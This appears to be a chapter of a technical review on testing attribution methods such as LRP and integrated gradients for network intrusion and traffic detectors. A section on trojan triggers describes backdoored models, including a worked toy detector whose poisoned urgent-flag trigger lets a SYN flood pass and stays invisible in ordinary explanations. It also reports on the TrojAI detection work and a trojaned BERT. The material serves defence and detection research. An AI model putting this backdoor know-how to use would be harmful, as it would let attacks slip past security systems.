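Removal tests change the flow but not the detector. Some tests instead change the detector, or change the flow only in ways that make no difference to the detector. These other tests assume that an explanation should change when the detector starts to compute something else, and stay the same when only an irrelevant detail of the input changes, such as whether a column runs from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes both kinds of test, which researchers can run without knowing the correct explanation.

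### Scrambling the weights or the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two randomisation tests and ran them on image classifiers. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values and compared the explanations before and after. They randomised the layers cumulatively from output to input, or randomised a single layer and left the others unchanged. In the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a second network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. This network had only memorised its training data and did no better than chance on new images.

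The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed clearly in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, gave almost the same maps however many layers were random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a network. In the label test, its maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the handwritten digit. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later found a bug in the code that had kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random. In their own runs, randomizing the last layer still left the maps unchanged. Guided backpropagation therefore fails the test, though less completely than the original result suggested.

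After Adebayo and colleagues scrambled several blocks of layers, gradient times input and integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird, and the absolute values of the attributions still ranked the pixels in a similar order. But the signs changed so much that the rank correlation between signed attributions fell to zero almost at once. The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input, so a black pixel with the value 0 gets an attribution of 0 from any network, trained or not.

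Flow tables often contain many zeros, so the same thing would happen there. Suppose 50 of a flow's 80 columns are 0, and a trained and a scrambled detector produce unrelated attributions for the other 30. The rank correlation between the sizes of the attributions would still average 0.93, because the same 50 columns rank last in both. If the signs were included and were also unrelated, the correlation would average 0. A test on flows should therefore keep the signs and compare only the columns that aren't zero.

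Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP itself. They grouped its epsilon rule with gradient times input, which is correct for ReLU networks but does not cover LRP's other rules.

### Why later layers barely affect positive-only relevance

Raising the weight of h₁ in the toy SYN-flood detector from 3 to 5 increases the attack score from 1 to 3. Basic LRP changes from (6, −4, −1) to (10, −6, −1) for the SYN rate, packet length and duration. The positive-only rule changes from (1, 0, 0) to (3, 0, 0), but the two maps are identical after each is divided by its total. Lowering the weight to 0.5 reduces the score to −1.5 and cancels the alarm. The positive-only map becomes (−1.5, 0, 0), so all the relevance is still on the SYN rate, but its sign is reversed.

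In the toy detector this happens because only h₁ raises the score, so the rule always sends everything there. Sixt and colleagues found a more general cause in deep networks. Passing relevance down one layer amounts to multiplying the list of relevances by a matrix, in which each column holds the shares that one unit gives to the units below it. For a network with *n* layers, the whole backward pass is:

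R⁽⁰⁾ = Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ · R⁽ⁿ⁾

Under the positive-only rule, none of the shares is negative. Each layer then replaces the columns that reach it with mixtures of one another, and mixing makes them more alike. Sixt and colleagues prove that a long enough product of such matrices approaches a matrix *C* of rank 1, which means that all its columns point in the same direction *c*. For some fixed vector γ:

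C = cγᵀ, so Cv = (γᵀv) · c

The result is *c* multiplied by a single number, whatever relevances *v* arrive from the later layers. The later layers can therefore scale the map or reverse its sign, but they can't change how relevance is divided among the inputs.

This can happen within five layers, for example, if each layer has two units and each unit passes 75% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 25% to the other one. If all the relevance starts on the left unit, the left-to-right split is 75 to 25 after one layer and 51.6 to 48.4 after five. If it all starts on the right unit, the split after five layers is 48.4 to 51.6, so the two maps are nearly the same although they explain opposite starting points.

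Negative shares prevent this. Suppose each unit receives contributions of 3 from the unit directly below and −1 from the other, so the basic rule gives them shares of 1.5 and −0.5. After five layers, relevance that started on the left becomes (16.5, −15.5), and relevance that started on the right becomes (−15.5, 16.5). Each map still adds up to 1 and the two are easy to tell apart, but they consist of large numbers that nearly cancel.

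The theorem assumes that the matrices settle towards a limit and that no two columns of that limit are orthogonal, as they would be if two units drew on entirely separate inputs. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how close they come to this limit. They put two random lists of relevance into a late layer, propagated both, and measured the cosine similarity of the results. They used 200 test images for each of three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network.

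| Rule or method | Do different relevances converge to one map? |
|---|---|
| Basic LRP | No |
| DeepLIFT | No |
| Positive-only | Yes, among the fastest |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | Yes |
| Alpha-beta, α = 5, β = 4 | Considerably on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16 |
| Composite | Yes on ResNet-50; on VGG-16, only below the fully connected layers |

The theorem also covers the w-squared and bounded-input rules when they start a positive-only pass, because they never produce negative shares. DeepLIFT avoids the problem because positive and negative relevance influence each other as they move down through the layers. When Sixt and colleagues removed that mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. The composite's result on VGG-16 means the later layers could strengthen or weaken whole regions of a photograph but could not change which details stood out within a region.

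Even the six-layer network converged almost completely under the positive-only rule, with a typical cosine similarity above 0.999999. Fully connected layers converge faster than convolutional ones because all units in a layer share the same inputs, and most detectors that read flow tables are fully connected. But the theorem gives little reason to expect convergence in a detector with one hidden layer, which has only two matrices to multiply.

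As a result, the map may not depend on the class being explained. On VGG-16, the positive-only explanations of "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same photograph were practically identical after scaling. An analyst who wanted to know why a deep detector scored "botnet" above "port scan" could get the same map for both classes and take it as support for either. Sixt and colleagues suggest that researchers overlooked the problem partly because the photographs they usually test on show one object each, so a map that marks the object looks right for whatever class the network predicts.

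*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) instead interprets these maps as showing the input information that the network uses in its decision, not a score for each input. That might explain why such maps have helped to detect spurious correlations. On this interpretation, an analyst would be wrong to read a relevance of −4 as evidence against an alarm, because that treats the relevance as a score.

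### The reply to the weight test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that an explanation should respond to the model's weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when those weights are randomized. Several of them helped develop LRP, so they have a stake in the outcome, but their main arguments can be checked on paper.

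Two tests gave conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants changed less under scrambling than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients did. But they did clearly better than those three methods in a removal test on 1,000 photographs, which replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches in each photograph with blurred copies.

Part of the conflict comes from the way the weight test measures change. Many studies use SSIM, a measure of similarity between images, which includes this factor for each patch of two maps A and B:

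(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about 0 and the factor is close to its minimum size. Random numbers used as an explanation would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so part of their good score may come from noise that is present even without scrambling.

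Binder and colleagues also show that scrambling from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour in place, for three reasons:

- **Ignored inputs stay ignored.** If the lower layers don't respond to an input, no later layer can use it. A faithful explanation must give it no relevance before and after scrambling.
- **Skip connections preserve the output.** Some networks, such as ResNet-34, add a layer's input directly to its output. Scrambling one such layer hardly changed the class scores, so a faithful explanation should hardly change either.
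- **Large values tend to stay influential.** Suppose one unit has the value 5 and another has the value 1, and both get random weights. If the first unit raises the next layer's sum, there is only about a 6% chance that the second raises it by at least as much.

In their view, the test can show whether an explanation responds to scrambling at all, but the amount of change can't be used to rank the methods that do respond. They also question whether a network with random upper layers is relevant to a trained model in use. That depends on the task. The test matters little to an analyst examining one alarm, but an engineer comparing two versions of a detector needs explanations that differ when the versions do.

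The reply weakens the weight test more than it weakens the convergence result. Sixt and colleagues' theorem doesn't involve SSIM or random weights, and their comparison of cat and dog maps used a single trained network. Maps for two classes should have much in common because the classes share all the lower layers, but a map that barely changes between them can't explain why their scores differ.

This is compatible with the good results in removal tests. When Gibaru and Nyiri blurred patches of photographs, the positive-only rule scored far higher than basic LRP. If the lower layers respond most strongly to the one object in view, blurring that object lowers the score of the correct class, even if the map would be the same for every other class. Removal tests that follow only the predicted class can't detect this fault, but it would be simple to repeat them for the runner-up class.

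The test's result also depends on the data. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld built tasks whose images contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed a modified version of the test on these tasks. Guided backpropagation's failure on ordinary photographs may therefore be partly due to trained and random networks both responding to the only object in the image.

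### Revised versions of the weight test

Hedström and colleagues proposed two fixes in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023) and developed them further in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). The later paper also lists faults in the original test: its outcome depends on the order in which the layers are scrambled, how the maps are prepared, the similarity measure, the model and the task.

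The **smooth model parameter randomisation test (Smooth MPRT)** averages each explanation over many slightly perturbed copies of the input before comparing trained and scrambled networks. Averaging removes much of the noise that made gradients look sensitive. On a flow table, however, the perturbed copies can break the rules that link the columns.

**Efficient MPRT** doesn't compare the maps with each other at all. It scrambles the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes:

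score = (ξ_scrambled − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

Here ξ is the complexity of the explanation, which Hedström and colleagues measure by its entropy. If scrambling raises it from 2 to 3, the score is 0.5. The random-number program now scores only about 0, because its output is equally complex before and after scrambling. But this formula can also miss a change in the explanation. If scrambling moved all the relevance from the SYN rate to the duration, the explanation would be completely different but no more complex, so the score would be 0.

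Hedström and colleagues report that both versions are more reliable than the original. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) has since used the efficient version on satellite and aerial images. *Playing the Network Backward* instead compares the routes that relevance takes through the network, which differed between trained and scrambled networks even where the final maps looked alike. This comparison helps a researcher check whether a rule responds to the weights, but an analyst sees only the final map.

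### Shifting the zero point of the inputs

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed the input in a way that provably makes no difference to the network. They added a constant vector *m* to every input and corrected the biases of the first layer to match:

x′ = x + m, b′ = b − wᵀm, so wᵀx′ + b′ = wᵀx + b

Every unit has the same value as before, and the two networks have the same outputs and gradients for every matching pair of inputs. If the explanation changes, it must therefore depend on how the inputs are encoded.

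The toy detector shows how large the effect can be. Its columns run from 0 to 1. Subtracting 1 from each shifts the range to −1 to 0 and changes the flagged flow from (1, 0.5, 0.5) to (0, −0.5, −0.5). The biases in h₁ cancel, h₂ gains a bias of 4, and the attack score is still 1.

| Method | Columns from 0 to 1 | Columns from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (6, −8, −2) | (6, −8, −2) |
| Basic LRP and gradient times input | (6, −4, −1) | (0, 4, 1) |
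| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | (6, −4, −1) | (0, 4, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of column minimums | (6, −4, −1) | (6, −4, −1) |
| Positive-only throughout | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Positive-only, then w-squared | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Positive-only, then bounded-input | (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.67, 0.33, 0) |

Under basic LRP, the SYN rate drops from the main reason for the alarm to zero relevance, and packet length changes from the strongest evidence against the alarm to the strongest evidence for it. The w-squared rule's explanation does not change, because the rule ignores the input values in the first layer. Neither does the bounded-input rule's, because the ends of each column's range move with the column.

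Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern on handwritten digits, using a network with three layers of 1,024 units. The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both codings, but gradient times input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline and LRP did not. Integrated gradients passed with the lowest pixel value in the data as its baseline, but failed when the constant differed from pixel to pixel, because one value could no longer represent black everywhere. SmoothGrad, which averages an explanation over noisy copies of the input, got the same result as the method it averaged.

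Engineers make this kind of shift when they standardise the columns of a flow table instead of rescaling them to run from 0 to 1. Both operations also divide each column by a constant, but the division doesn't affect gradient times input, because the gradient grows by the same factor as the value shrinks. Two teams could therefore build detectors that score each flow identically, yet publish opposite explanations because they prepared the columns differently.

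Whether this makes the explanations wrong is debatable. A row of zeros has the lowest value in every column in the original coding and the highest in the shifted one, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline compares the input with a different reference in each coding and may well give different results. Basic LRP is harder to defend, because users don't choose its baseline and may not realise that it has one.

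An engineer can use the same algebra to fix this by choosing a benign flow as the reference. Subtracting that flow from every row and correcting the first layer's biases leaves the detector's outputs unchanged. With the benign flow (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), basic LRP on the toy alarm assigns relevances of (3, 0, 0) to the features and −2 to the biases. Integrated gradients produced the same feature relevances with that flow as the baseline.

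### Sharp bends and smoothing

Small changes to a single flow can also disrupt its explanation. Ghorbani and colleagues called neural network interpretation fragile, and Sarpong and Commey consider it well documented that someone can deliberately alter an attribution map while barely changing the prediction.

Curvature, the rate at which a function's slope changes, can explain why a small change to the input may change the explanation a great deal while the score hardly moves. If the slope changes by at most *K* per unit of distance, an input change δ can change the gradient by at most *K* times the size of δ. A ReLU network has no finite *K*, because its slope jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. The score is continuous at these points, so a small step across one barely changes it.

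According to *Playing the Network Backward*, Dombrowski and colleagues proposed in 2022 to reduce the curvature by replacing ReLU with Softplus, a smooth version of the same function:

softplus(z) = (1/s) · ln(1 + eˢᶻ)

The setting *s* controls how sharply the function bends. Its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1 and never changes faster than *s*/4.

The toy detector's explanations change abruptly where h₁ switches on, which happens at a SYN rate of 0.5 when packet length and duration are also 0.5. The table compares gradient times input for two flows, one on each side of that point, with and without smoothing at *s* = 10.

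| SYN rate | ReLU detector | Smoothed detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | (0, −1, −1) | (1.3, −2.4, −1) |
| 0.51 | (3.1, −4, −1) | (1.7, −2.6, −1) |

The smoothed explanations are much closer together. For the flow that raised the alarm, h₁ is far from its switching point, and smoothing leaves the explanation at (6, −4, −1).

After smoothing, the explanation describes a slightly different detector. At a SYN rate of 0.51, the original gives a score of −1.94 and the smoothed one −1.76. A lower *s* makes explanations steadier but widens this gap. Using the smoothed detector for the alarms as well avoids the mismatch, provided that it still detects attacks. With basic LRP, relevance can become enormous, because Softplus, like the sigmoid, gives a positive output even when its input sum is 0.

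A jump in the explanation may also be faithful. A tiny change in the SYN rate has no effect on the ReLU detector just below the switching point and a strong effect just above it. The ReLU explanations reflect this correctly, but they mislead an analyst who expects two almost identical flows to have almost identical explanations. Someone who wants to know what the score consists of, rather than how it reacts to tiny edits, may prefer the smoothed version or an average over a larger neighbourhood.

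### What this means for traffic detectors

The randomisation and shift experiments described here all used images, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the weight and label tests to networks that locate objects in pictures. None of these studies tested a network traffic detector. The nearest evidence comes from El-Mahmoud and colleagues, who compared explanations before and after small changes to flows, but those changes were meant to fool the detector, so they were relevant to it.

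Neither the convergence theorem nor the shift argument depends on images, so both also apply to traffic detectors. How strongly a particular detector shows either effect has to be tested, which would take little work. Scrambling the weights takes a moment, and correcting the first-layer biases requires no training. The label test needs one more training run, which is quick for most flow-table detectors.

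Passing the weight test would show little by itself. With the w-squared rule in every layer, raising the weight of h₁ from 3 to 5 changes the toy detector's map from 45%, 50% and 5% of the score to 48%, 50% and 2%, but the map is still the same for every flow. A useful companion test would keep the detector fixed, replace the flagged flow with an unrelated one, and check that the explanation changes.

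## Tests against known right answers

Unlike randomisation tests, these tests start from a detector whose important inputs are already known and check whether an explanation finds them. Researchers can build the detector so that its reasoning is visible, plant a signal in its training data, or use a known fault in a real dataset. The results are reliable only to the extent that the known answer describes what the trained network uses, which may differ from what its builder intended or what the data made possible.

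Even knowing exactly how a detector works doesn't fully determine the right relevance scores. The toy SYN-flood detector has a simple, known formula that uses all three columns, but the formula doesn't determine whether the SYN rate should score 6, 4.5 or 1. Tests against known answers therefore usually check which inputs an explanation ranks highest and ignore the sizes of the scores.

### A classifier that matches prototypes

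Fauvel, Chen and Rossi (2022), in *A Lightweight, Efficient and Explainable-by-Design Convolutional Neural Network for Internet Traffic Classification*, present LEXNet, which identifies the application behind a flow from the size and direction of its first 20 packets. They trained it on traffic from 200 applications. It works in three steps:

1. Convolutional layers turn the 40 input values into a grid of the same shape, with a list of 32 numbers at each of its 40 positions.
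2. The network compares every position with 340 stored prototypes. A prototype is a list of 32 numbers copied from one position in a training flow, and it belongs to one application. For each prototype, the network keeps only the closest match.
3. A final layer adds up the weighted similarity scores to give a score for each application.

The explanation marks the positions where the predicted application's prototypes matched. For one application, it marked the size of the second packet (44 bytes) and the direction of the eighth.

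Fauvel and colleagues then explained LEXNet with Grad-CAM and SHAP and counted how many of the prototype positions each method ranked highly. The last row of the table shows the expected result of choosing at random among 40 positions, calculated from the average of 1.7 prototypes per application.

| Method | Found when choosing as many positions as there are prototypes | Found among the top ten positions |
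|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 8.2% | 38.9% |
| SHAP | 5.9% | 27.4% |
| Random choice | about 4% | 25% |

SHAP did barely better than chance. Fauvel and colleagues conclude that only a design like theirs ensures faithful explanations, but they did not test LRP, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that a match at position 8 means the network used packet 8. But LEXNet's convolutions mix each position with its neighbours. Between the input and the prototype layer there are 11 successive filters, each three packets wide, so the values at position 8 can depend on any packet from the first to the nineteenth. If a filter subtracts the size of the previous packet from the size of the next one, its value at position 8 depends on packets 7 and 9 but not on packet 8. LEXNet's explanation would still mark packet 8, and a method that correctly marked packets 7 and 9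 would score zero.

The marked positions also leave out part of the calculation. The final layer uses all 340 similarity scores, and training starts with a negative weight between each application and every other application's prototypes. The model may therefore assign a flow to one application partly because the flow doesn't resemble another application's prototypes.

The answer key is reliable about where the prototypes matched inside the network, but not about which packets produced the match. Grad-CAM and SHAP may have scored low because their explanations were bad, because the key was wrong, or both. Fauvel and colleagues call LEXNet's explanations faithful by definition and did not test them by changing the marked values. Replacing the size of packet 8 and measuring the similarity score again would be a direct check. A version of LEXNet with filters only one packet wide would give a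 much more reliable key, though it would probably be somewhat less accurate.

### Two designs that replace attribution

Two designs from 2026 try to make attribution after training unnecessary. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) presents XSEC, which adapts prototypes to flow tables. Each prototype has a mask with a value close to 0 or 1 for every column. XSEC multiplies the flow by the mask, encodes the result and compares it with the prototype. It explains a verdict by adding up the masks of the predicted class's best-matching prototypes, weighted by similarity.

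A column that every mask sets to 0 can't affect the verdict, so XSEC can reliably identify it as one the detector ignores. Its ranking of the other columns is less reliable. Suppose one mask selects the SYN rate and duration with a similarity of 3, and another selects the SYN rate and packet length with a similarity of 2. The explanation gives 5 to the SYN rate, 3 to duration and 2 to packet length. Duration ranks second even if the encoder has learned to ignore it.

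Traffic-CBM, the classifier by Jin and colleagues that combines flow statistics, packet sequences and bytes, reduces each flow to 18 numbers, which they call concepts. Each concept comes from a specified part of the input, such as the gaps between packets or the bytes of the fourth packet. The class scores are then a sum of functions of single concepts and pairs of concepts:

z = β₀ + Σᵢ gᵢ(cᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ gᵢⱼ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

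This sum shows each term's contribution. Dividing a pair's contribution between its two concepts still requires a choice, and in one dataset several pairs mattered more than many single concepts. The concepts come from ordinary neural networks, so if the bytes of the fourth packet made a large contribution, the formula doesn't show which bytes were responsible.

The three designs differ considerably in how much accuracy they lose. The table compares each with its closest counterpart, which is LEXNet without prototypes for LEXNet, an ordinary fully connected or recurrent network for XSEC, and Traffic-CBM with an ordinary final network for Traffic-CBM.

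| Design and data | Accuracy | Closest counterpart | Best conventional network in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEXNet, 200 applications | 89.7% | 89.7% | 90.4% |
| XSEC, network intrusion | 99.15% | 99.42% | 99.45% |
| XSEC, NSL-KDD | 99.92% | 99.92% | 99.96% |
| Traffic-CBM, CipherSpectrum (AES128) | 96.0% | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| Traffic-CBM, CSTNET-TLS 1.3 | 75.8% | 79.7% | 89.5% |

The loss is negligible on easy tasks but substantial on CSTNET-TLS 1.3, which has 119 classes. LEXNet's prototypes instead increase the time per flow on an ordinary processor from 20 to 103 microseconds.

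The XSEC and Traffic-CBM teams tested their own explanations, which Fauvel and colleagues did not. Shreekumar and colleagues ran three tests on XSEC. In the first, they kept only the top-ranked columns and randomised the rest. In the second, they copied the top columns into a flow of another class, and in the third, they randomised the top columns alone. On the network intrusion data, XSEC did best in the first two tests. In the third, it did about as well as the other methods but worse than occlusion, which replaces features and records how the output changes.

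When Jin and colleagues removed the five highest-ranked concepts, accuracy on CipherSpectrum fell from 96.0% to 13.4%, but removing the five lowest-ranked left it at 95.5%. The ranking reflects what the final layer uses, though they had built this part of the model to be readable. To test whether the concepts relate to the traffic itself, they altered the gaps between packets in six flows. Timing ranked among the top three concepts in three of these flows and among the bottom five in the rest. At one level of disturbance, confidence fell by 0.41 in the first group and by 0.02 in the second. This is the right kind of test, but it covers only six flows and one of the 18 concepts.

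### Planted signals

Researchers can test explanations of an ordinary detector by planting a signal in its training data. For example, they could give a flow table an extra column that matches the attack label in every training row, train the detector, and check whether the explanations rank that column first. LRP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all passed a similar test in Arreche and Abdallah's study, but most real detectors rely on many columns, which makes the task harder.

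A network may not learn a planted signal. If the SYN rate already separates attacks from benign flows, for example, the network may barely use the planted column. It may also use columns that the designer considered irrelevant, as the linear model did on Hooker and colleagues' artificial dataset. Before scoring explanations against the expected answer, evaluators should check that the verdict changes when they alter only the planted column and stays the same when they alter the supposedly irrelevant ones.

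El-Mahmoud and colleagues used the columns changed by an attack as the right answers. They altered flows to fool the deep detector, then checked whether the altered columns ranked highly in the explanations.

| Explainer | Overlap with top feature | Overlap with top three | Average rank of altered columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.06 | 0.20 | 73 |
| SHAP | 0.00 | 0.00 | 123 |
| Protocol-aware LIME | 0.15 | 0.38 | 41 |
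| Protocol-aware SHAP | 0.04 | 0.12 | 88 |

This key is weak because it records what the attack changed, and the detector may have reacted to only some of those changes. The fast gradient sign method, one of the attacks in the study, normally changes every column that has any effect on the error, and changes them all by the same amount. The list of altered columns can then include most of the table, and the study doesn't explain how it narrowed the list.

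### Trojan triggers

A trojan is a planted signal with a hostile purpose. An attacker tampers with a model, for example by poisoning its training data, so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the input. The US agency IARPA ran the TrojAI research programme to find such models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of an intrusion detector that lets through any traffic carrying the attacker's hidden trigger.

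The toy detector shows what attribution could contribute. Suppose that poisoned training data has added a fourth input, the TCP urgent flag *u*, and a term that lowers the attack score:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂) − ReLU(2x₂ + 2x₃) − 5·ReLU(2u − 1)

Without the flag, *u* is 0 and the new unit is off. The SYN flood still scores 1, and both basic LRP and the plain gradient assign 0 to the flag. Explanations of ordinary alarms are therefore the same as before the poisoning, so an engineer could not detect it by inspecting them. When the attacker sets the flag, the score falls to −4 and the flood is classified as benign. The table gives three explanations of that score.

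| Method | SYN rate | Packet length | Duration | Urgent flag | Bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP | 6 | −4 | −1 | −10 | 5 | −4 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 6 | −4 | −1 | −5 | 0 | −4 |
| Positive-only LRP | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

Basic LRP and integrated gradients both show the trigger clearly. Because the trigger lowered the score, the positive-only rule doesn't show it at all and assigns all the relevance to the SYN rate.

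In TrojAI, attribution worked well on reinforcement learning agents. A team from SRI computed the gradients of each agent's outputs with respect to its observations, using only situations without a trigger. In one example, a benign agent had negative attributions that discouraged it from walking into lava, while a trojaned agent had none. A classifier trained on these gradients separated trojaned agents from benign ones with an AUC of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It reached 0.98 on a randomised version of the environment without retuning.

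In this case, planting the trojan changed how the agent processed ordinary observations, which doesn't happen in the toy detector. The method also identifies trojaned agents but doesn't show what the trigger is. The classifier learned from agents already known to be trojaned or benign, and the owner of a single traffic detector is unlikely to have a similar collection.

Explanations of a trojaned version of BERT, a language model, did point to the trigger. The model's attention shifted to the trigger word whenever it appeared in a text, regardless of context. This helps an analyst only if they have an input that contains the trigger.

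Without such an input, the programme's teams had to search for the trigger. Trigger inversion uses gradients to adjust inputs step by step until the model's prediction changes. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful approach, but warn that methods which adjust inputs directly may struggle with triggers that are complex or depend on high-level features. Two-part triggers are also difficult. One team studied trojans in models that read both images and text, which activate only when the image and the text each contain their half of the trigger. Searching for both halves together raised the detection AUC from 0.6 to 0.92. A traffic trigger could likewise require both a particular packet size and a particular delay.

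Searches also found patterns that nobody had planted. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans and trace them to shortcuts in training data, such as grass that always appears behind cows in pictures. Natural trojans caused many false alarms, which one team reduced by checking whether a suspected trigger matched the ordinary differences between two classes. An explanation that marks a natural trojan would score lower against the planted answer, even if it correctly described the model.

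### Shortcuts in real datasets

A shortcut in a real dataset makes a more realistic test, because a detector can learn to rely on it without anyone planning this. Shreekumar and colleagues describe a clear candidate in their network intrusion data. Each packet carries a time-to-live value (TTL), which every router on its path lowers by one. In most benign flows the smallest TTL was 31, while malicious flows often had different, typically higher, values, such as 254. Some systems start at 32 and others at 255, so a single router would produce these two numbers. The difference may therefore come from how the test machines were configured rather than from the attacks. Shreekumar and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is specific to this dataset.

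XSEC ranked the minimum TTL among its top three features for one benign and one malicious flow. LIME ranked it 10th and 31st, and SHAP 8th and 10th. Shreekumar and colleagues count this in XSEC's favour because the feature separates the classes. However, LIME and SHAP were explaining a different network, which may have relied less on TTL. Comparing the methods would require changing only the TTL, from 254 to 31, and measuring both networks' responses.

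Two errors suggest that XSEC does rely on the TTL shortcut. XSEC missed a malicious flow with a TTL of 31 and flagged a benign flow with a TTL of 254, as a detector using the shortcut would. But most other values in the malicious flow were 0, which may also explain why XSEC missed it.

In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) found problems in the traffic generation, flow construction, feature calculation and labelling of CIC-IDS-2017. They rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic records. One problem was that CICFlowMeter ended a TCP flow at the first FIN packet, so the last few packets of the connection became a separate flow. If such a fragment is labelled as an attack, a detector can learn to treat a few packets without data as an attack. A faithful explanation would then highlight the low packet count and empty payload, even though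 the closing packets of a normal connection look the same.

Jacobs and colleagues (2022) developed Trustee, described in *AI/ML for Network Security*, to find shortcuts like these in trained models. Trustee trains a decision tree to imitate a model, then produces the tree and a report that an expert can check for suspicious rules. They used it to find shortcuts and other weaknesses in published network-security models. A tree can show a rule for the whole dataset, whereas an attribution covers one flow at a time. But as with Alzubi and Stahl's tree, the tree can match the model's verdicts while using different columns, so a suspicious rule still needs testing on altered or newly recorded traffic.

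Autoencoders trained only on benign traffic can also rely on misleading features, even though they never see an attack label. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) used explanations to show that image-based detectors can flag the right images for the wrong reasons. A traffic autoencoder might likewise raise a correct alarm because the attacking machine had an unusual TTL, and miss the same attack from a machine with an ordinary one.

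In encrypted traffic, plain-text names and addresses are the obvious shortcuts for a classifier. Jin and colleagues removed IP addresses, hardware addresses and ports from their data. In CipherSpectrum, they also replaced the server names with zeros but kept the packet lengths. On one version of this dataset, four classifiers that read bytes reached F1 scores of 0.34 to 0.39, while one that reads packet sequences reached 0.98. The low scores are consistent with the byte-based models normally depending on readable names, but the study doesn't report their scores with the names in place. Testing one trained classifier with and without the names, as Di Monda and colleagues did, would give a firmer known answer for judging explanations.

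### When the true explanation looks wrong

If a detector uses only the minimum TTL, a faithful explanation assigns the whole score to the TTL. This would look wrong to an analyst, as the port did in the Heartbleed example, because analysts know that attacks have no characteristic TTL. A security team that chooses its explanation method by how convincing the results look may therefore choose one that hides the detector's reliance on the TTL. The detector may then fail on another network, where harmless machines send packets with an initial TTL of 255 and attackers use 32.

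Even a method that works as designed can hide a shortcut. Let *t* be the TTL divided by 255, and let the detector's score be 4*t* − 2, with an alarm above 0. At a TTL of 254, the score is 1.98. Basic LRP assigns 3.98 to the TTL and −2 to the bias, which reveals the shortcut. At a TTL of 31, the score is −1.51, and the detector passes the flow because the TTL is low. But basic LRP assigns 0.49 to the TTL, as if it were weak evidence of an attack, and attributes the benign verdict to the bias. An engineer asking why this flow passed would probably overlook the TTL. Integrated gradients, with the attack flow (TTL 254) as the baseline, assign −3.5 to the TTL, which is the entire difference between the two scores.

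## Relevance propagation in detectors of vehicles and road signs

Driver-assistance systems use box detectors, which are networks that draw a rectangle around each vehicle, pedestrian or sign in a camera image and label its class. Anyone can see whether a relevance map covers the truck in a photograph, so these maps look easier to check than maps of network flows. But a map that covers the truck can still be unfaithful, because the detector may have relied on the road around it.

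Most published tests of explanation methods predate 2025 and used detectors that newer models have replaced. The work from 2025 mostly applies these methods to newer detectors and does little to test the methods.

### Choosing a box and a number

A classifier returns one score per class, but a box detector produces many candidate boxes, each with several numbers. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, write each candidate as a list with three parts:

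d = [L, O, P]

*L* holds the coordinates of the box, *P* holds a probability for each class, and *O* is the objectness score, the estimated probability that the box contains an object of any class. Some detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, have no objectness score. The detector discards candidates with low confidence and keeps only the most confident box when several overlap heavily.

LRP has to start from a single number in a single box. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, start from the score of class *y* in box *k* and set every other output to zero:

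R(b, c) = f(b, c) if b = k and c = y, and 0 otherwise

They also explain segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. In these networks, the pass can start from all the pixels labelled "bus" or only from those on the bus's wheels.

A detection can depend on an objectness score as well as a class score. Suppose a detector multiplies an objectness of 0.9 by a "truck" probability of 0.8, for a confidence of 0.72. If fog lowers the objectness to 0.3, the confidence drops to 0.24, and with a threshold of 0.5 the detector no longer reports the truck. A relevance map of the class score can't show why the truck was missed, because that score is still 0.8.

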